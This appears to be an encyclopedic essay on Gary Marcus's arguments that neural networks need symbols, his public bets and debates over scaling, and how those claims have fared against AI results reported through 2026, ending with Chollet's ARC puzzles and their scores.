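# Gary Marcus and the critics of deep-learning scaling

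## Why Marcus argues that neural networks need symbols

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He earned his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, with a thesis on how children learn the regular and irregular forms of words, and later founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Since the late 1990s he has argued that common neural networks, unlike human minds and ordinary computer programs, lack a way to apply one rule to any input, familiar or not. Much of what he has since said about language models is based on that claim.

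### Networks, scale and symbols

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Its nodes are arranged in layers. Each node holds a number, called its activation, and sends it to the next layer through connections, each of which multiplies the number by a weight. When the output is wrong, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of that training is called pretraining.

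Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (the weights), data and computing power while keeping its basic design. Researchers have found that prediction error falls in a regular way as scale grows. These patterns, called scaling laws, gave companies reason to expect bigger models to be better.

Symbol manipulation applies explicit rules to variables and structures, as algebra, logic and ordinary software do. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) broke it into four parts: variables (such as x), instances (such as 3), bindings that tie the two together (x currently equals 3), and operations (add 2). The rule y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers nobody has put into it. A programmer writes the rule once and needs no examples. Neurosymbolic, or hybrid, AI combines symbol manipulation with neural networks.

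In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus distinguished interpolation, filling in between known examples, from extrapolation, getting the right answer on cases outside their range. He thought neural networks were good at interpolation but poor at extrapolation. He also granted that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. The case for scaling starts from a similar idea, that if the training data cover enough of the world, few cases will fall outside their range.

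### The identity task

Marcus's clearest demonstration uses four-digit binary numbers. It appears in *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test: what people answer | 1111 | 1111 |
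| Test: what the network usually answers | 1111 | 1110 |

The rule is identity, f(x) = x. Marcus chose it because it applies to every possible input and gives each one a different output, so memorised answers don't help with a new input. The network has one input node and one output node for each digit, with a layer of hidden nodes between them. Every training example ends in 0, but the test item ends in 1. People still copy the final 1, while the network outputs a 0 in its place.

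The reason lies in how back-propagation changes a weight. For a connection from node *i* to node *j*, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the sending node, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the receiving node and $\eta$ is a small constant. In every training example the fourth input node is 0. So $a_i$ is 0, the product is 0, and the weights leading out of that node never move from their starting values. The network learns nothing about what a 1 in that position would mean.

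Something similar happens at the output nodes. The fourth output node should be 0 in every training example, and training adjusts the weights feeding it using only its own error. It therefore learns to stay off, even as the other three learn to copy. The output nodes share a hidden layer, but Marcus argued that this does not solve the problem because each node must still learn its own connections from that layer.

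The idle input node is not the only cause of the failure. In another simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 possible four-digit binary inputs (1110 becomes 0001), and then to copy only those ending in 0. The network still could not copy 1111, even though its last input node had been on many times during the inversion training.

A system with a variable doesn't have this problem, because its procedure doesn't depend on which digits appeared in earlier inputs. It stores f(x) = x, binds x to 1111 and returns 1111.

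Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer is a sound induction, since no number in the training data ends in 1. He also acknowledged that some networks succeed. If a single node represents the whole number and its one connection has a weight of 1.0, the network copies every number correctly. But he argued that such a network *implements* a rule, much as a copying circuit in a computer chip does. He was arguing against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks could do without rules altogether.

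Researchers still dispute how far the result extends. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on how the inputs are presented and how the algorithm trains, and treats the controversy as still open. Modern LLMs also use a different kind of network, the transformer, whose attention mechanism can carry material from one position in a text to another with the same weights at every position. They solve the four-digit puzzle easily. The identity task therefore cannot be used to judge current models, but it shows exactly one way a network can fail. It also provides a distinction between implementing rules and eliminating them that is still central to the debate in 2026.

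### The infant experiment

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could extend a pattern to new material, which networks of this kind seemed unable to do. Each infant spent two minutes hearing three-word "sentences" of nonsense syllables, in either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard 12 test sentences made entirely of new syllables, half in the familiar pattern (such as "wo fe wo" for the ABA group) and half in the other. A light flashed beside the speaker while each sentence played, and the team measured how long the infant looked towards it. The parents wore headphones playing music so that they could not cue their infants.

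Of 16 infants, 15 looked longer during sentences in the unfamiliar pattern (9.0 seconds on average against 6.3). A second experiment controlled for features of the sounds, such as voicing, that might have revealed the pattern, and again 15 of 16 looked longer (7.35 seconds against 5.6). The third compared ABB with AAB. Both patterns contain a doubled syllable, so noticing the doubling would not be enough to distinguish them, but all 16 infants told them apart. Because every test syllable was new, statistics about which syllable follows which could not explain the result. A simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning at the time, failed the same test in the team's simulations.

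McClelland and Plaut, who worked on neural-network models of the mind at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the findings did not help settle whether infants learn abstract rules, and described several ways in which statistical learning might produce the same results. In *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, Alhama and Zuidema (2018) asked what a network needs before it starts the task, since seven-month-olds have already had seven months of listening, whereas the simulated networks began with no experience.

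The evidence that seven-month-olds can extend patterns to new words is now mixed, despite the finding's fame. In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues tried to extend the finding and then replicate it closely. Geambașu and others later ran a replication with 96 infants in four laboratories, published in 2022, and found no difference in looking time between the two patterns. There is little doubt that adults extend patterns to new words, and that is enough for Marcus's argument about machines.

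### Missing records and hallucination

Marcus's other early complaint is that ordinary neural networks have no separate records for individuals. In a database, changing one person's record leaves the others alone, and looking up a missing entry returns a blank. A network stores what it has learned about one comedian in weights that it also uses for other comedians. It can therefore attribute one person's facts to someone similar, and it answers a question about a missing fact with whatever usually fits a person of that kind. Marcus found database-style records "surprisingly absent" from research on neural networks.

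In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, come from the same process by which LLMs generalise. His favourite example, given in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, is the false claim that he owns a pet chicken named Henrietta. He also cites a faulty AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer, which Shearer had sent him. Marcus wants systems in which facts are "first-class citizens", rather than something developers hope will emerge from enough data.

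Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* offers a rival explanation of hallucination, likening the model to a pupil who guesses C on a multiple-choice question he can't answer. Even "John Smith" has a tiny chance of being the right answer to a question about who negotiated a treaty, while a blank has none. If this explanation is correct, developers could reduce hallucination by rewarding "I don't know" when a model lacks the answer, without changing its structure. If Marcus is right, the model needs a store of facts that it can consult. Both could be true, since guessing explains why a model answers at all without the relevant information, and Marcus's account explains why its wrong answer is so often true of someone similar. A model that looks facts up in a search engine gets its records from outside, which is close to what he prescribes.

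### From criticism to a programme

*Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, brought the argument to general readers. They also set a goal of building AI with "deep understanding", able to look at any scene and answer a journalist's questions of who, what, where, why, when and how. They linked their technical complaint to trust, arguing that nobody should trust an unreliable system and that trust also requires values and good engineering practice.

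A year later Marcus set out four steps towards what he called robust AI:

- **A hybrid architecture**, which joins learning from data with operations over variables.
- **Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal.** His example is that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the size or colour of the bottle.
- **Reasoning** that draws conclusions from this knowledge.
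- **Cognitive models**, meaning internal accounts of people and things that the system updates as events unfold. Other writers usually say "world models".

Marcus wrote that without structured internal models, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. He used GPT-2's mistakes as evidence. When a prompt said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". When a prompt said that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. In each case it produced the right kind of answer, a place or a number, but did not keep track of the situation.

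That prediction now looks wrong if "structured internal models" means models that engineers build by hand, because GPT-2's successors answer such questions about laundry and frogs correctly without them. It can still hold if networks can learn such models through training, but then the need for a separate symbolic component is much less obvious.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from reward), had argued the opposite in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that seventy years of AI research show that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, came from closed domains, whereas common sense is open-ended. He also pointed to successful hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through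 a tree of possible moves, and Google Search combined them with a symbolic store of facts. Marcus was thus using a generous definition of a hybrid well before the systems now in dispute existed.

### The debates with LeCun and Bengio

Two pioneers of deep learning debated this with Marcus in public. One was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who met him at New York University in October 2017. They agreed that deep learning alone would not produce human-like thought, that common sense was unsolved, and that machines needed better internal models of the world. But Marcus wanted systems to start with more built-in structure than LeCun, who wanted as little as possible. LeCun's own work includes a good example of such structure. Convolution, the technique he did most to develop, builds into an image network the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture,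 a property Marcus described as innate to the network.

The debate with Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal in December 2019, was friendlier. Bengio had just given a major conference talk in which a central theme was the failure of neural networks outside their training distribution. According to Marcus, Bengio also spoke during the debate of passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique. Marcus accepted deep learning as a component and praised Bengio's work on causes and modular structure, though he doubted it would be enough. They still disagreed about how to achieve reasoning. Bengio hoped to get it from new kinds of neural network and saw no need to attach a classical system of rules to an existing one.

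LeCun later became a prominent critic of LLMs himself. One of his arguments is that errors compound. Suppose each word has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer permanently off course. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays sound is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is below 1% for *e* = 1% and *n* = 500. The argument's weakness is its assumption that errors are independent and permanent. The formula doesn't apply to a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, as models now do in long chains of reasoning. LeCun's other argument is that text contains too little information for a model to learn how the physical world behaves. He proposes systems that learn from video and similar data to predict an abstract representation of what happens next.

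This turn led to a dispute over credit. Marcus complained in 2022 that LeCun was presenting as new the criticisms that he and others had made for years, and that LeCun had attacked him for making. His complaint about Bengio was milder. In a 2021 podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he recalled that nobody paid attention to the problem of extrapolation until Bengio took it up, and that a reviewer in the 1990s had called his work a "terrorist attack" on the field. Marcus's papers on extrapolation date from 1998, well before both men's recent statements, though the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised related objections to neural networks a decade before him. He has less claim to credit for LeCun's remedy, since LeCun's proposed world models are learned networks with no symbols in them.

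### Does the hybrid now exist?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that while working through unfamiliar puzzle environments the model wrote itself compact notes recording the current level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of numbered mechanisms, and which control did what. ARC Prize called this a symbolic world model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for the idea. He described his verdict as very tentative. He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he regretted that outsiders knew so little about how the system works.

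Astra's notes are symbols, since they bind named items to values that change as the game goes on. Marcus predicted that capable systems would need symbols when many of his opponents thought them a distraction. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the notation came out of training. A defender of scaling can say that the theory predicted this, because a general learning method with enough data and computing power will discover symbols where they are useful. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued in 2022 that a network could learn symbolic reasoning. Marcus anticipated this dispute in his 2001 book, where he wrote that if a new learning algorithm passed his tests, the open question would be whether it offered an alternative to operations over variables or an implementation of them.

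When a model writes notes and reads them back, its neural network still does the reasoning and is not guaranteed to apply a rule the same way every time. The model can get that guarantee by handing a calculation to ordinary software. A model that calls such tools is a hybrid by the standard Marcus applied to AlphaGo, but it is also a network that learned when to call them. The evidence supports his view that symbols are useful much more strongly than it supports the idea that researchers must design them into the system's core.

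The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised the question again two months later. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had verified every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

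Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave AI only part of the credit. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have managed alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. He compared the result to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

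Crediting Lean is fair up to a point. Lean is entirely symbolic, and without it nobody would yet have grounds to trust the proof, but its role was to check the argument, not to find it. The wider record gives less support to Marcus's point about human guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast that *Quanta Magazine* drew between Alpöge's months of expert steering and the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which reportedly came from a single prompt. (Williams puts that release at 706 significant results.) Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and that Claude then went far beyond him near the end. Expert guidance may have been necessary for this theorem at the time, but it was not a general requirement for new mathematics.

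Marcus got the proof's length wrong through no fault of his own. He gave it as 250,000 pages, the figure in Alpöge's announcement, but a day after his post Alpöge admitted that the number was a "joke". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long for anyone to have digested, so it is too early to accept Marcus's suggestion that the proof may contain no new ideas. He did himself more harm by promoting a commentator's claim to have refuted the proof. Mathematicians found that the supposed errors were harmless tautologies, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among those who criticised Marcus for spreading the claim.

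What the proof implies for other fields depends on how many of them have answers that a machine can check, as mathematics does. Marcus thinks few do, because formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but hard to achieve in biology, business or robotics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made nearly the same distinction but reached the alarming conclusion that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his remarks in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

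## "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall": the 2022 claim, the replies and the bets

Marcus published his best-known attack on scaling, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. It argued that bigger models would become more fluent without understanding more or deserving more trust, a narrower claim than the title's suggestion that progress was about to stop. Marcus later complained that few people had read past the title.

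### What the essay said about scaling

His target was a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and collaborators at OpenAI measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows. For size, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $L$ is the loss (the error in predicting the next piece of text), $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. A model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower, so each further gain costs much more than the last.

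Marcus objected that this loss measures how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also thought some abilities were already lagging. DeepMind had tested models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, and found that scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had concluded that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

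Marcus cited the 2021 NetHack Challenge as evidence for the value of symbols. NetHack is a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 in points. Marcus suspected that success required reasoning about the game's objects and how they relate. The result is real, but it is narrow because it compares only points, no entry came close to finishing the game, and the symbolic program relied on its programmers' knowledge of NetHack.

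The essay gave no date and no score that would count as hitting the wall, which is one reason people still argue about it.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander replied that June in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a new model fails at something trivial, a bigger model then succeeds, and the critics find something slightly harder. Alexander reran Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It passed between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was, and scored 4.5 out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one prompt, a character adds grape juice to cranberry juice. The original GPT-3 had the character die, while the newer version had the character take a sip to see if the taste was ruined.

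In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer had risen but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models had more data about word sequences but still had no model of the world. His collaborator Ernest Davis objected that Alexander had rerun only the old version's failures, so he "couldn't detect backsliding". If two equally good versions of a model each get any prompt right half the time at random, rerunning only the old version's failures will show the new one getting half of them right, but will miss the prompts that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. When Davis ran the full set of questions on the newer GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

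Davis was right about the method, but Alexander has since proved right about the prompts themselves, which current models handle easily. Alexander took up a harder question in his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, arguing that prompts of this kind could never show that a model lacks a world model. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while his rough figure for the human brain, which he called "irresponsible", was 100 trillion. GPT-3 reasoned less badly than GPT-2, and he didn't see how the failures of systems far smaller than a brain ruled out a still larger one reasoning well.

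He also offered a different account of what a world model is. Perhaps brains begin by predicting simple patterns, then build layers of abstraction until some of the layers behave like logic. A five-year-old to whom he put Marcus's questions scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a component that adults have. Alexander put his confidence in this account at about 50-50. He then made five forecasts:

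- Before 2030 there will be a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 (97%).
- Before 2030 one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old (66%).
- The first system that most people agree is artificial general intelligence (AGI) will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%).
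- It will also do so without a paradigm shift in which people deliberately add neurosymbolic parts (66%).
- It will need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and longer inputs (40%).

Marcus took up the last two in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, though neither man named a stake. Marcus put the chance that AI needs some paradigm shift at 90%, and that it needs symbols at 80%. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3, but bigger, could follow whole novels and films and tell people when to laugh.

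The first forecast has come true, since Marcus himself wrote of "obvious and immense progress" in *Two years later* (March 2024). Each man could win one of the last two. Marcus had said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. A model that keeps notes and calls other software is close to that, which would help Marcus on the fifth forecast. But if the note-taking comes out of training, as it seems to have with GPT-6 Astra, nobody deliberately added the symbols, and Alexander would win the fourth.

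### The image bet

Alexander's first post took its title from a separate bet with a reader called Vitor about compositionality, the way a whole's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. Image generators in 2022 were bad at this. When a prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought solving the problem would require a genuine world model. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 the best generator would get every detail right for at least three of five such prompts, with ten attempts at each.

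Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the scores. The best models got none of the five right in June 2022, one that September, two in January 2024 and, by Alexander's own marking, three in December 2024. In June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander. Alexander had declared victory once before, after three months, but backed down when professional raters disagreed.

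Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times to draw his own line-up of five characters, which included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

Training on the old prompts can't be the whole explanation, because one reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments gave ChatGPT altered versions of Marcus's 2022 examples, including a horse riding a cowboy, and got good pictures. Other generators did worse. Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. GPT-4o also failed on a prompt from Alexander that had more elements. By 2025 the best system could combine a few elements in new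 ways but made mistakes as the number of elements grew. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### From pretraining to reasoning models

By late 2024 doubts about pretraining had spread to the industry. In November the press reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In February 2025 Marcus wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

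Progress continued through another method, which was to train language models, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model" of this kind, in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster at about that time on three of its four metrics. The exception was based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that the pace roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 but for Anthropic's only in late 2025, as one would expect if each company sped up when it adopted the new training at scale.

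Marcus deserves credit for saying that training larger models of the same kind on more text would not be enough for reasoning, since the companies did need another method. But the method they found was more learning, with no hand-built symbolic component.

### The 2026 jump in pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining then recovered. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are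 natural, the probability given to the right text rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller drops in loss.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break came from both scale and better methods, one after the other. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in a model released around March 2026 that combined two years of research, and then enlarged its models several times in quick succession. This account fits the timing of the break, though gw offers it only as a baseline for judging other explanations.

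Better methods have mattered in the past. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. But their models were tiny by current standards, and the study ends before the 2026 jump. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help only in large models, so their effect can't be split between scale and method. Without knowing how much computing power and data went into each of OpenAI's models, outsiders can't work out how much of the jump came from scale and how much from better methods. They can say that scale alone is an unlikely explanation, and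 that pretraining had not reached a permanent wall.

The new data partly support Marcus's other point, that loss is not comprehension. Kaplan, whose scaling laws Marcus criticised in 2022, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text. He writes that it helps forecast the model's strength after pretraining but does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broad indexes of capability show no break matching the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The indexes may also miss something, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant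 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Reliability

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning is at its best when "rough-ready results" will do. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, is a good recent test of that claim. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the team built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%.

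This design meets most of the complaints from 2022. Repeated tries show when a model fails a question it previously got right, and variants make a memorised answer less useful. Requiring three correct answers in a row inevitably lowers scores, since a model that slipped at random on 3% of tries would manage it only 91% of the time. Marcus is still right that a model can fail at something easy. He was wrong to expect so little improvement, because 73% of the wrong answers on this exam came from visual perception, not from the everyday verbal reasoning that he and Davis used to test. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

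### The bets on AGI

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, and others raised the stake to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks, of which AI would have to do at least three for Musk to win: explain a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't reply. The film, novel and proof tasks now look achieved or close to it, with three years left, so Marcus might have lost the bet.

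Marcus's second offer to Musk was much safer. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against this, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the stake to $10 million. No bet followed, but Marcus would have won. The retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* rates as "mostly false" a forecast by Musk that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year.

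The one formal bet on AGI is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if a panel of judges decides that AI can perform eight of ten tasks by then. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Success may take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, but ten separate systems would not count.

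| Task | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it | Close. Models answer questions about video, but seeing is still a weak point. |
| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond the literal text | Probably achieved |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Close. Checking facts against sources helps, but errors remain. |
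| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly achieved. GPT-6 Astra can work through unfamiliar puzzle games. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Close, if software checks every citation |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length is no longer a problem, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are. |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, nearly unaided | Not achieved |
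| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, nearly unaided | Not achieved |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, nearly unaided | Disputed, with strong candidates in mathematics |
| Convert written proofs into a computer-checkable form | Probably achieved. The clarified test asks for 20 papers out of 20. |

Marcus said in September 2026 that he knew of none of the tasks that AI had achieved. That was already a strict reading. It became harder to maintain for the last task two months later, when a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out of Anthropic, although that task is to convert existing proofs. The discovery task is less clear. In July, Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes him thanking Anthropic's model Fable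 for working on it during the World Cup final, which sounds like little human involvement. But a bare counterexample may not shift a paradigm, and Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that he still wanted a result that could "tell a story".

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If no AI writes a book or screenplay of prize-winning quality, AI must complete all eight of the other tasks, including the discoveries, for him to win. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. He may still be the favourite, but if so, it is mainly because the bet includes tasks that very few people could do.

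### Has Marcus moved the goalposts?

Commenters on Alexander's 2025 post made this charge, pointing out that models now pass the tests Marcus once used against them. Marcus replied that his main claim in 2022 was that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Pinker, his former supervisor, defends the changing examples in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He calls them scientific probes and says that Marcus and Davis need not rest their case on them as they would on a benchmark or a long-term bet.

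That defence works for individual prompts, and Marcus's main test has hardly changed. In 2014 he asked for a program that could watch any television programme and answer questions about it, and versions of that task appear in both the Musk offer and the Brundage bet. But the bar for AGI did rise, from three tasks out of five in 2022 to eight out of ten in the 2024 bet. According to the bet's terms, four of them "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". He and Brundage said openly that they had drawn on tests of both AGI and the highest human ability, but a system could pass a test of AGI and still fall short of the best humans.

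Marcus's short-term forecasts have done well. He correctly expected GPT-4 to keep making basic errors of reasoning. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and none is known to have done so. His record is worse when he has judged the whole method's future by a current weakness. In 2020 he took GPT-2's mistakes as evidence that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, but the same approach, greatly scaled up and combined with new training methods, produced the systems of 2026.

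Marcus's economic warnings have fared worst. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI might be a "dud", and warned that an industry built more on promise than on commercial use could face a severe correction. The leading companies now have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. In November 2026 he admitted that their high valuations had lasted longer than he expected.

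## Other critics of scaling and the tests they set

Other researchers share Marcus's doubts about scaling but for different reasons, so a result that addresses one critic's objection can fail to address another's. LeCun mainly objects that text contains too little information about the physical world. François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati deserve the most attention because they built tests whose scores anyone can track from year to year.

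### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks AI researchers have long been wrong to measure skill at particular tasks. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and priors (what it knows at the start) into skill at new tasks.

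He published a set of puzzles to go with the definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) describe a simple one in *PotARCin*. Every row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the cell's position sets the colour of the whole row in the answer: red for left, yellow for middle, green for right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising rules doesn't help. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement.

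ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps this format but usually combines several rules. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the puzzles with small games. Scores on it depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its input and memory.

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| | o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
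| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 (as released) | April 2025 | 3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% |
| | Best contest entry | December 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% |

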